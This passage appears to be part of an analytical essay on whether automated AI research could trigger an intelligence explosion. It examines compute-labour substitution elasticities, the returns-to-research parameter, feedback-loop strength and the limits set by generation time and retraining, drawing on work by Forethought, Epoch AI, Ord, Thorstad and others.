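Automated researchers also run on the same kinds of chips as experiments, so a company that runs more copies may have to run fewer experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so it must have started below 1%. With equal weights and an elasticity of one, diverting half of a company's experimental compute to the copies would reduce a tenfold speed-up to about sevenfold. Few models fully cover these trade-offs. *Efficiency vs Capability in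 the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), for example, covers only AI replacing human labour and leaves shortages of experimental compute to future research.

### Estimating the elasticity

The best-known attempt to measure the elasticity is *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* by the economists Whitfill and Wu (2025). They collected 27 observations from between 2014 and 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

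Whitfill and Wu looked at how the companies responded as computing became cheaper relative to staff. Suppose wages double relative to the price of computing. A company that minimizes its research costs will use four times as much computing per employee if the elasticity is 2, about 40% more if it is 0.5, and the same amount if it is zero. They could therefore estimate the elasticity from how computing per employee changed with relative prices.

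Their main estimate was 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. With equal weights in the formula above, a hundred times the labour would then give about 35 times the output.

But raw computing may be the wrong thing to measure. If researchers have to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, each experiment needs more computing as those models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore also measured the number of near-frontier experiments a company could run, which they calculated by dividing its research computing by the computing it uses to train its models. With this input, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, adding researchers without adding experiments would bring no speed-up.

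The same history supports both answers because, relative to wages, computing became much cheaper while frontier-scale experiments became more expensive. The companies bought much more computing per employee. This could mean that they were replacing people with cheap chips, or that they were paying more and more for experiments they could not do without.

The data cannot show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. You's estimate for the same company and year suggests that experiments used nine times as much computing as final training runs, though the two estimates may define research slightly differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed constant, but it may well have changed over a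 decade.

The assumption weakens the second estimate more. Training computing appears on both sides of that equation, once as the basis for research computing and once as a measure of how large frontier models have become. The result therefore largely compares training computing with itself, and prices can explain only the change in staff numbers. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong", because their assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant.

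The first estimate is not robust either. It falls to 1.49 if the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 if the price of computing is calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below one rather than above it. The practical difference is smaller than this suggests, because at 0.89 a hundred times the labour would still give about seven times the output. The wage data are also patchy, and the headcounts include staff who do no research.

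Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. Anson Ho and Whitfill had already called for experiments in a 2025 essay for Epoch AI, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, and in September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues were still asking companies to run them. In the ideal trial, a company would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing and compare their progress. Using AI agents as the labour would be cheaper. The cheapest option would be to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the computing, or both.

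The manager survey would probably not help much. In the formula with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises output by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and no manager can guess that accurately. Increasing labour a hundredfold multiplies output by about 2 in the first case and 30 in the second, so an experiment has to increase labour by a large factor to distinguish them. AI agents make that affordable. Trammell proposes a similar test for parallel losses, in which larger and larger groups of agents spend a fixed time on one problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently.

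### Getting more from each experiment

Proponents reply that automated researchers could get more from the same chips, and Forethought lists several ways. They could test ideas on smaller models and use the results to predict what would happen on larger ones. OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing. Automated researchers could also think harder about which experiments to run, catch bugs beforehand, and stop an experiment as soon as its result was clear. And they could concentrate on work that needs little computing, such as improving the instructions for existing models and the software tools around them.

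These replies do not depend on a high elasticity. Better experiments have the same effect as more computing, so they raise the limit on output. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in labour alone roughly doubles output. If the researchers also learn five times as much from each unit of computing, output rises to 1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.005), or about 9.5 times its original level.

Nobody has measured how large that gain would be. Some of the improvements have an obvious limit. If bugs ruin half of a company's experiments, eliminating every bug can at most double the number of useful results. Choosing better experiments has no such limit, but it requires research judgement, where AI has so far been weakest. Some evidence supports the proponents. GovAI cites a 2025 paper in which AI systems were, at least in some situations, better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would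 work.

Extrapolating from small models would speed up research less than it seems, because human researchers already do it. If people can learn what they need from models at a thousandth of full scale, today's pace of progress already reflects that. To speed research up further this way, automated researchers would have to extrapolate from models at a hundred-thousandth of full scale, or extrapolate kinds of results that people cannot.

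Forethought also expects experiments to need less compute as algorithms improve. If researchers could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. This helps if useful experiments stay the same size. If they have to be nearly as large as the best model, Whitfill and Wu note that better algorithms don't increase the number of experiments a company can run, because they make the experiments and the best models more efficient by the same proportion.

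### A company with a tenth of the researchers

Many people find the case for a large speed-up more convincing when they consider the reverse case. GovAI argues that AI progress would probably slow dramatically at a company that had the same chips as a leading laboratory but only a tenth of the researchers, or researchers who worked at a tenth of the speed. If losing nine-tenths of the labour would slow progress so much, it seems that a large increase in labour should speed it up just as much.

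That last step doesn't follow. With equal weights and fixed experimental compute, the formula gives:

| Elasticity | A tenth of the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 4.3 |

The lower the elasticity, the more the company with a tenth of the researchers slows down, and the less extra researchers help. If ten people have ten machines and each person needs one, sending nine people home leaves nine machines idle, while hiring ninety more leaves ninety people without a machine. Someone who believes in a severe shortage of experiments should therefore expect the company with fewer researchers to slow down dramatically.

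The thought experiment does refute the cruder view that chips alone determine progress and researchers hardly matter. It also leaves sceptics to explain why today's companies happen to be near the point at which more researchers stop being useful. They could answer that companies choose their balance of staff and chips deliberately, and would stop hiring if another researcher added less than the same money spent on computing. But that explains only why the balance is sensible at today's prices, not what would happen if labour suddenly became a thousand times more plentiful. So even a strong intuition about the slow company is not an estimate of how quickly the fast one would progress.

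### Methods that work only at scale

Small experiments can also be misleading. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, greatly outperforms older designs when trained with a lot of computing power, but only slightly when trained with little. Researchers who tested it only on very small models might have seen a minor improvement and not pursued it.

Hans Gundlach and colleagues argue in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that much past progress has been of this kind. Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 a year at small scale. At those rates, efficiency doubled less than half as often at small scale.

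This matters because forecasters usually calculate algorithmic progress as whatever improvement is left over after accounting for growth in training compute. If many of the improvements paid off only because training compute was growing, then the calculation credits researchers with gains that they could not have made on a fixed stock of chips. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which

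capability = (the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute) × training compute

Suppose algorithm quality and training compute both start at 100, and capability is 10,000. If automated researchers double algorithm quality while training compute stays the same, capability remains 10,000. If training compute doubles too, capability rises to 40,000. Forethought raises a related worry that each increase in computing may have given researchers a fresh set of easy discoveries, and that this supply would stop if hardware were fixed.

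Cunningham and colleagues also offer another explanation for the pattern. Companies knew they would soon have more computing power, so they looked for methods that would work well with more of it. They had little reason to look for methods that make the best use of a fixed amount, so such methods may remain undiscovered. If so, the historical figures reflect what researchers were looking for and would not limit automated researchers who looked for something else.

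The pattern is a good reason to lower any speed-up estimated from past algorithmic progress, but it doesn't show by how much. Computing power would also keep growing for a while after full automation, although far more slowly than the number of researchers could.

### If every step is harder than expected

Qureshi's first sceptical argument is that each step of the loop could be harder than proponents expect. The copies may cost more to run, get in each other's way and need more experiments. These problems combine, so the illustrative cases below calculate them together. They assume a company with 2,000 researchers, equal weights, and a loss from parallel work that reduces the combined output to its square root.

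| | Copies | Increase in labour | Elasticity | Speed-up before parallel losses | Speed-up after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 20 million | ×10,000 | 2 | 2,550 | 50 |
| Middle | 2 million | ×1,000 | 1 | 32 | 6 |
| Unfavourable | 20,000 | ×10 | 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

The sceptical argument about the number of researchers is weak, because in the middle case a tenfold error in the count changes the speed-up by a factor of only 1.8. Even the hundredfold range in GovAI's estimate changes it by little more than a factor of three. The argument about experiments is much stronger. With the same 2 million copies, lowering the elasticity from 2 to 0.5 reduces the speed-up from 16-fold to 1.4-fold.

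Forethought guesses that full automation might shorten the doubling time of AI efficiency from about six months to one or two, a speed-up of between three and six, which is close to the middle case. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate a higher speed-up of 25 for a superhuman AI researcher. With equal weights and fixed experimental compute, no number of researchers could reach 25 if the elasticity were below about 0.82, even if they lost no efficiency by working in parallel. Someone who accepts the figure of 25 must therefore believe either that thought can replace experiments fairly easily or that AI will choose experiments much better than people do.

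Most of these figures also overstate the gain over today's pace. The 2,000 researchers already have AI help, so replacing them adds less labour than the headcounts imply. If AI already makes research 1.7 times as fast, as the AI Futures Project infers for Anthropic, a sixfold speed-up over unaided researchers is only about 3.5 times today's pace. If that speed-up stayed constant, a distance of ten years would take almost three years to cover.

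## Speed: whether progress accelerates or fades

The 3.5-fold speed-up in the middle case describes the first day of full automation, and there is no reason for it to stay constant. As automated researchers make AI more efficient, the same chips can run more of them, which speeds up research. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Progress accelerates if the number of automated researchers grows faster than the amount of work each further gain requires.

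Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson use a toy model to show how progress can slow in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen, two researchers need three months for the six, and four researchers need four and a half months for the eighteen. Each doubling takes longer because the work triples while the workforce only doubles.

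Now suppose the work needed for each doubling grows by only half each time, from two papers to three and then to four and a half. The doublings take two months, then one and a half, then a little over one. If the series continued forever, the times would add up to eight months. At that point the model has infinitely many researchers, so in reality something would end the growth earlier. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress accelerates only if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the last.

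### The condition for acceleration

Several recent models of recursive improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe technological progress in general. Applied to AI, it is

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

where A is algorithmic efficiency, L is research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ covers losses from working in parallel, as in the previous section. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers raises efficiency by the same percentage every year. If β is 0.5, that percentage halves each time efficiency quadruples.

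Toby Ord shows what happens when AI supplies the labour in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). The amount of labour is then the computing available for research, C, times the efficiency with which it runs AI. Replacing L with C × A gives

rate of increase of A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

Dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate, δ × C^λ × A^(λ − β). If computing is fixed, growth speeds up when the returns to research, r = λ ÷ β, exceed one and slows down when they are below one. When research effort grows steadily, r is also the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative effort, so forecasters can estimate it from the record of human research.

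Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β. His exponent and the ratio λ ÷ β both exceed one when λ is greater than β, but their values usually differ. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the ratio is 1.2 and Ord's exponent is 1.1.

Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes four months and β is 0.5. With λ at 0.6, each doubling takes about 7% less time than the last, and ten take about 30 months. With λ at 0.4, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes about 7% longer than the last, but ten still take only about 56 months.

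| Doublings of efficiency | r = 1.2 (λ = 0.6) | r = 1 (λ = 0.5) | r = 0.8 (λ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 months | 20 months | 23 months |
| 10 | 30 months | 40 months | 56 months |
| 20 | 45 months | 80 months | 167 months |

How much r matters depends on the distance to TAI. An accelerating loop would reach TAI about six months before a fading one if TAI is five doublings away, and ten years before if it is twenty doublings away. Whether there will be an intelligence explosion therefore matters less to someone who thinks automated researchers will already be close to TAI.

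The length of the first doubling matters at least as much. If it takes one month instead of four, every time in the table falls by three-quarters, and ten doublings take 14 months even when r is 0.8. In an example from Forethought, the first doubling takes one month and r is 0.7. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. Forethought thinks this might be roughly as fast as the best AI systems improve today, when today's pace includes growth in hardware and spending.

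Whether growth accelerates depends on r, the ratio of λ to β, but how sharply it accelerates depends on λ minus β. Forethought's examples leave out losses from parallel work, which amounts to setting λ at one. With r at 3, each doubling then takes 63% as long as the last, so a first doubling of 30 days is followed by doublings of 19, 12 and 7.6 days. With λ at 0.5 and the same r, each doubling takes 79% as long as the last, so the first 30 days are followed by 24, 19 and 15. Taking r from one source and ignoring λ can easily make the acceleration look too abrupt.

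All these figures assume fixed computing, but developers would have no reason to hold it fixed. If computing grows steadily and r is below one, the growth rate of efficiency settles at r ÷ (1 − r) times the growth rate of computing. With r at 0.8, efficiency grows four times as fast as computing, so a company that doubled its research computing every year would eventually double efficiency every three months, slightly faster than in the example's first four months. This growth depends on a supply of new chips, so it isn't self-sustaining acceleration. But as long as that supply continues, an r a little below one does not make progress slow.

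### Estimating the returns to research

As long as people do most of the research, r is roughly the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software, measuring effort by the number of researchers in the field. Forethought reports their central estimates as 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (in terms of the training data it needs), 1.1 for linear programming, 3.5 for programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, and 0.8 for computer chess.

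Forethought considers image recognition the most relevant of these fields to today's AI. The 90% range for its r runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so even this estimate allows for a loop that fades. Forethought's much rougher estimate for algorithms of all kinds is an r of about 4, because the median algorithm for large problems has become 28% more efficient each year while measures of the number of American programmers have grown by about 7% a year.

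Forethought first adjusts these numbers upward. Fine-tuning, better supporting software and running models faster could raise r by up to a factor of two, because they multiply the gains from better training methods. New capabilities that efficiency data do not capture might double r again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments, while automated researchers on fixed hardware would have a constant amount.

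The final range extends proportionally as far below 1 as above it, so it gives no reason to expect acceleration rather than fading. The adjustments rest on judgement and are larger than the gap between 1.4 and 1. The data favour fading if the two upward adjustments are too generous, and acceleration if computing shortages matter less than Forethought assumes.

The underlying data have other weaknesses. Counting researchers misses changes in how good they are. The image-recognition figure measures how efficiently systems can be trained, whereas the number of automated researchers depends on how efficiently they can be run. The fields are also far narrower than AI research, and it isn't obvious whether a broader field runs out of ideas sooner or later than a narrow one.

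The value of r is also unlikely to stay constant. Forethought expects it to fall towards zero as software approaches physical limits, and concludes that the earlier automated researchers arrive, the more likely r is to still be above one. An early onset leaves a longer distance to TAI, but the loop may also run faster.

Ord warns more generally, based on his mathematics, that returns measured over a limited range cannot establish whether growth will explode unless the form of the growth equation is already known. Returns may change outside that range. He adds that near the borderline, small differences can greatly change how growth behaves, while measurements of AI progress are rough. The present evidence on r largely fits this description, since it is rough and close to the borderline.

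### Is the loop sustaining itself already?

Cunningham and colleagues apply a related test to the period in which people still do much of the research. They multiply three links in the loop:

loop strength = r × capability gained per unit of efficiency × research productivity gained per unit of capability

The acceleration is self-sustaining if the result is above one.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency, the staff of frontier laboratories and the supply of AI chips have each roughly tripled every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows by a factor of 2.7 (one unit on a natural logarithmic scale). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The loop then sustains itself if each ECI point raises research productivity by at least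 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so to meet this threshold, switching from Opus 4.7 to 4.8 would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside Claude Code in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's staff have since reported producing about four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 1 × 6.5 × 0.09, or nearly 0.6.

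At that strength, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which makes research about 1.5 times as productive. But with r at 1, the next doubling takes twice as much research, so it takes about 35% longer than the last one if parallel work has no diminishing returns. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, staff would have had to become almost 12 times as productive.

By autumn 2026, Anthropic staff with access to the company's best internal model were estimating a gain of about that size. But that model is presumably more than 16 points ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point would still be below the threshold.

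Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. The figure also describes what people produce, and labour is only one input to research. If labour accounts for a third of research and experimental compute doesn't change, four times as much labour multiplies research output by 1.6. That works out to about 3% per ECI point and a loop strength of 0.2.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose productivity grew from 1 to 1.25 over the first eight points and from 1.25 to 4 over the last eight. The average would still be 9%, but the recent gain would be between 14% and 15% a point, just short of the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did. They don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

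The value of r matters just as much to the result. They cite several estimates of algorithmic progress besides the threefold one, and each implies a different r if research inputs triple every year:

| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency | r | Productivity gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training phase, small models | ×1.5 | 0.4 | 42% |
| Main training phase, frontier models | ×2.5 | 0.8 | 18% |
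| Main training phase, language models in general | ×3 | 1.0 | 15% |
| All training methods, 2025 estimate | ×3.5 | 1.1 | 13% |
| All training methods, 2026 estimate | ×10 | 2.1 | 7% |

If algorithmic progress is tenfold a year, a gain of 9% per index point would be enough for the loop to sustain itself, and it would already be doing so. But that estimate is hard to reconcile with the index. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, which accounts for nine or ten points a year. Tenfold algorithmic progress would add another 15, for a total of about 25, but the best score has risen by only about 14 points a year. This check is rough because there are few data on training compute since 2024, but it suggests that the lower estimates of algorithmic progress are closer to the truth.

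An error in the estimated growth of research inputs would also affect the estimate of r. Computing used for AI coding has recently grown much faster than threefold a year. If this has made total research effort grow faster, but algorithmic progress has not accelerated equally, r is now below one.

### After full automation

A loop with a strength of 0.6 now might not fade after full automation. Today, doubling efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, because people still have to direct and check the work. Once AI does all the work, doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. The last two links in Jones's equation then multiply to one, so the loop strength equals r.

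The links would be worth more than that if the new researchers were also better at their jobs, and less if they had to wait for chips to run experiments. For example, if labour and experiments have equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of one, doubling labour raises output by a factor of only 1.4, so r would have to exceed 2 for progress to accelerate. Forethought has already lowered its estimate of r to allow for such shortages, so a forecaster who uses its range of 0.5 to 2 should not adjust for them again.

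Revenue creates a second feedback loop, because better models earn money that can buy more training compute. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, ten times the training compute adds 15 ECI points. The AI Futures Project's method associates the same rise with a tenfold increase in revenue. If companies spent all their extra revenue on training compute at constant prices, each tenfold increase in revenue would pay for the next, even without better algorithms. This calculation overstates the loop, because revenue also grew for reasons other than better models, and nobody could buy ten times as many chips at today's prices. Investors also still finance much of what the laboratories spend. But the revenue loop doesn't have to sustain acceleration by itself, because Cunningham and colleagues show that the strengths of the two kinds of loop add up. They left revenue out of their calibration, partly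 because the larger economic loops work more slowly.

Before this year's evidence, forecasters thought a large acceleration was unlikely. In a METR study from August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave 8%.

### When AI improves only some of the parts

A loop can also accelerate for a while and then stall because AI is good at only some of the work, a pattern Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Amdahl's law applies to computing as well as to working time. If AI can improve only one of two processes that each use half the computing needed for training, making that process ten times as efficient raises overall efficiency 1.8-fold. Another tenfold improvement adds only 9%. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, as in making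 models run faster, and less with new model designs, which take many to test.

METR found something like this in a July 2026 experiment with NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. Contributors' accounts suggest that each 1% speed-up costs about $2,500 in human labour. AI agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, and people got better returns from spending beyond that point.

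The agents' curve comes from a single run on one task, so it is weak evidence. It also shows the effect of spending more on the same model, whereas the loop depends on each model building a better one. If every new model levels off later than the last, progress could still accelerate. The experiment does suggest that a very large number of copies of today's agents would soon run out of things they can improve.

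### Ideas get harder to find

Most sceptics of acceleration appeal to diminishing returns. Qureshi's next two sceptical arguments, after the one that each step may be harder than expected, are of this kind. Economists have good evidence for the general pattern. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that steady progress takes more and more research in fields from agriculture to semiconductors.

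The philosopher David Thorstad gives other examples of falling research productivity in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Summary* of the paper. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Rich countries spent over 60% more on agricultural research in 1991 than in 1971, but yields per acre were growing 15% more slowly. Thorstad argues that even a small decline in research productivity becomes large when it compounds over many cycles of self-improvement.

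These examples are evidence that β is above zero, which both sides accept, but they don't show that r is below one. In fields such as drug discovery, progress doesn't produce more researchers, whereas a more efficient AI system lets the same chips run more AI researchers. A commenter on the *Summary* replies similarly that AI's research output can grow faster than the difficulty of the work.

Semiconductors are a good test because they are a classic case of ideas getting harder to find. According to Forethought, Davidson estimated that the cost of computing historically halved about seven times for each doubling of cumulative research spending, and about five times for the graphics chips used in AI between 2006 and 2022. These values may be somewhat too high, but a field can clearly show steep diminishing returns in the economists' sense and still have an r well above one. So to rule out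 acceleration, a sceptic needs evidence that ideas are getting harder to find faster than the AI workforce grows, not just that they are getting harder to find.

Thorstad's point about compounding is right for long runs. With r at 0.8 in the earlier example, the twentieth doubling takes about fifteen months, compared with four for the first. The same decline slows progress much less over five or ten doublings. The strength of his argument against a short timeline therefore depends on how far away TAI is when the loop begins.

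Thorstad is also arguing against a bigger claim than short timelines require. The singularity hypothesis, as he defines it, requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are far more intelligent than people. On one account, from the philosopher David Chalmers, they would have to exceed us by as much as we exceed mice. Thorstad reasonably says that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence. But TAI could arrive long before that point, and a short timeline may need only a few years of fast growth, or even of slowing growth.

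History offers some precedent for acceleration too. Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the past million years the growth rate of the human population was roughly proportional to its size. In his model, as in the loop, more minds produce more ideas, which support more minds. Human population growth has since slowed, so this is a precedent for an acceleration that lasts a long time and then ends.

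Thorstad is more convincing on particular arguments for the explosion. Chalmers observed that a small difference in ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to a very large difference in what they could design. Thorstad replies that this is a single case from the beginning of computing, when many discoveries were easy, and that talent for design may not be the same as intelligence.

Thorstad also criticises Nick Bostrom, who inferred from the history of hardware and software that systems double in capability every 18 months and that improving them therefore gets easier as they become more powerful. In Jones's equation, doubling at a steady rate with constant effort would mean that β is zero. But the semiconductor industry needed more and more research to keep up its pace, so much of the improvement that Bostrom credits to the systems came from that extra work. Thorstad's remaining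 objections, about bottlenecks and physical limits, concern how long the growth could last.

### Choosing a scale for intelligence

Thorstad's last argument about growth is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the quantities that contribute to it. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing have brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on a circuit has grown 33-million-fold in fifty years, but few people would say computers have become 33 million times as intelligent.

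However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. Chess players are usually rated in Elo, which Ord notes is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength. If one player is twice as strong as another on the basic measure, the stronger player's odds of winning are two to one. A gain of 400 Elo points multiplies a player's odds by ten. A program that gains 400 points every decade is therefore improving linearly in Elo and exponentially in its odds against a fixed opponent. Both descriptions are correct, and it isn't clear that either is more natural.

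Intelligence in general is even harder to quantify, because people disagree about what to measure as well as how to put numbers on it. François Chollet, for example, sees intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how skilled it already is. On his view, a model that needed vast amounts of training data to pass a test might be capable without being especially intelligent.

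This weakens Thorstad's argument, but it equally weakens any claim that AI must be exploding because some measure of it rises exponentially. Ord notes that a measure can even go to infinity without anything remarkable happening. As a system makes fewer mistakes, the average time between them may rise without limit, while the share of answers it gets right only approaches 100%. He thinks METR's time horizon is somewhat like the time between mistakes. A model with an infinite horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of tasks in the test, but it could still be worse than people at learning on the job or coming up with new ideas.

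Cunningham and colleagues' condition for acceleration avoids part of the problem because it doesn't depend on the numbers one assigns to intelligence, only on how much more research gets done when algorithms improve. Suppose Epoch AI doubled every score on its index. A doubling of efficiency would then add nine points instead of 4.5, but each point would raise research productivity by half as much. The strength of the loop is the product of these two links, so it would stay the same. Thorstad's worry about slow gains still applies in a more precise form, because the condition fails if a doubling of efficiency adds too little to research output.

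The equation with AI labour avoids the problem differently, by counting workers. Ord says it describes a labour explosion rather than an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since the automated researchers could also make their successors cleverer whenever that helped more than making them cheaper. But a very large workforce with today's weaknesses in judgement might not amount to TAI, so anyone using the equation still has to say how much capability the greater efficiency adds.

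The ECI allows a rough comparison with today's pace. Ten doublings of algorithmic efficiency are worth about 45 points, or a little over three years of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. In the example with a first doubling of four months, an accelerating loop makes that much progress in two and a half years, averaging 1.3 times today's pace. The fading loop averages only 0.7 times today's pace, because the example leaves out the computing that today's developers keep adding. If the first doubling takes one month, the accelerating loop averages about 5 times today's pace and the fading loop about 3 times, so even a fading loop would be much faster than today's progress if it lasted for all ten doublings.

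## Duration: what would end the growth, and when

Even a self-improvement loop that is fading can bring a lot of progress if nothing stops it first. Acceleration can end long before growth does, because progress that has stopped getting faster may still continue at several times today's pace. For forecasting whether TAI will arrive by the end of 2036, the date that matters most is the later one, when progress returns to its ordinary pace or stops.

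Toby Ord describes a plausible sequence in his August 2026 paper for Forethought. Progress is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. It then accelerates as AI shortens the time between one generation of systems and the next. Once that time can't get any shorter, progress becomes exponential again at a much higher rate, then levels off as AI approaches the limits of how far it can improve. Acceleration ends with the second of these four phases, but much of the growth could come in the third.

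### How short one turn of the loop can get

The generation time is how long one turn of the improvement loop takes. It hardly appears in the models of the previous section, which treat improvement as continuous, so that each gain immediately speeds up the next. When r is above one, efficiency in those models becomes infinite at a finite date. Real loops run in steps, because people or AI systems have to design, train and test the next system before it can help with research.

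Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, gave an example in 1985 in which each doubling of computer speed takes less time than the last. Suppose AI does the work that doubles the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI then runs twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is four, so in theory infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

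If no doubling can take less than three months, the first four still take two years, one year, six months and three months, but every later one also takes three months. Ten doublings then take five years and three months instead of just under four years, and twenty take seven years and nine months. Speed never becomes infinite, but it increases sixteenfold a year once doublings reach that minimum.

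Ord proves that a loop made of discrete steps can reach a vertical asymptote only if the generation times, meaning the time each step takes, add up to a finite total. This requires them to shrink towards zero fast enough. If they shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, ..., the total grows without limit and there is no asymptote. If they shrink as 1, ¼, 1/9, 1/16, ..., the total is about 1.64 and an asymptote is possible. The size of each gain matters little, because adding the same small amount at each step is enough if infinitely many steps fit into a finite period, and no gain is large enough if they don't.

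Growth can be faster than exponential even when every turn takes the same amount of time. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each turn adds the square of its current value. It grows to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806, then passes three million on the fifth turn. If the same rule applied continuously, capability would become infinite by the end of the first turn.

Ord's result therefore doesn't by itself rule out a short timeline, which doesn't require a system to reach infinity. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to do so. A forecaster needs to know the minimum generation time and the gain per generation. If a generation takes at least three months, at most four fit in a year. Four doublings would make a system 16 times as efficient, and four tenfold gains would make it 10,000 times as efficient.

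Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and divide up work, in seconds. But the scaffold is only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher, so he expects these quick loops to run out of improvements unless the model itself changes too. Better methods for pretraining, the long main phase of training, take months. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times, which would help forecasters more than another estimate of when the curve becomes vertical.

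### Retraining

The largest models take several months to pretrain. If every generation has to be pretrained, very fast AI researchers in a self-improvement loop could spend most of their time waiting for models to finish training.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude in their paper for Forethought that training time would probably delay an intelligence explosion rather than prevent it. They argue that developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training takes two months and algorithms become 30 times as efficient, a developer can cut the training time to 20 days and use the remaining factor of ten to make the model more capable. Developers also weigh the value of finishing early against the price of chips when they choose how long to train, and they have more reason to finish quickly if the model will be out of date within weeks. Some improvements, such as better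 prompts and short fine-tuning, need no pretraining.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated the delay from retraining by assuming that training time must halve whenever software progress doubles in speed. In their rough median case, software has to double five times before progress becomes twice as fast, or six times with retraining, because one doubling goes into shortening the training. Including retraining changed the probabilities in their simulations by at most two percentage points.

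The effect is so small partly because they let training time halve as often as necessary, which Ord's minimum would eventually prevent. But the loop can speed up progress a lot before reaching that minimum. If training takes two months at the start of full automation, progress can become eight times as fast before a run has to fit into about a week. Nobody has shown that a developer could train a frontier model in a week, but there is no obvious reason it would be impossible with large enough efficiency gains used to shorten training.

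### Growth spurts

In the growth spurts discussed in the previous section, AI improves only some parts of training. Cunningham and colleagues describe two ways these spurts can end.

One limit on the growth is that the processes AI cannot improve come to use most of the resources. Suppose again that AI can improve only one of two processes that use equal resources, and that it doubles that one's efficiency every three months. Overall efficiency rises by 33% in the first three months, 20% in the next three, then 11%, then 6%. The total gain is 88% after a year, and further work on the same process cannot raise it above 100%. If algorithms ordinarily become three times as efficient each year, even a 100% gain equals less than eight months of algorithmic progress.

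The other is that the improving part reaches a ceiling. Code that uses a chip at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become twice as efficient, however many automated researchers work on it. These ceilings vary widely between parts. The training time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on its original task of predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, and algorithms that improve in this way may still have much room to improve.

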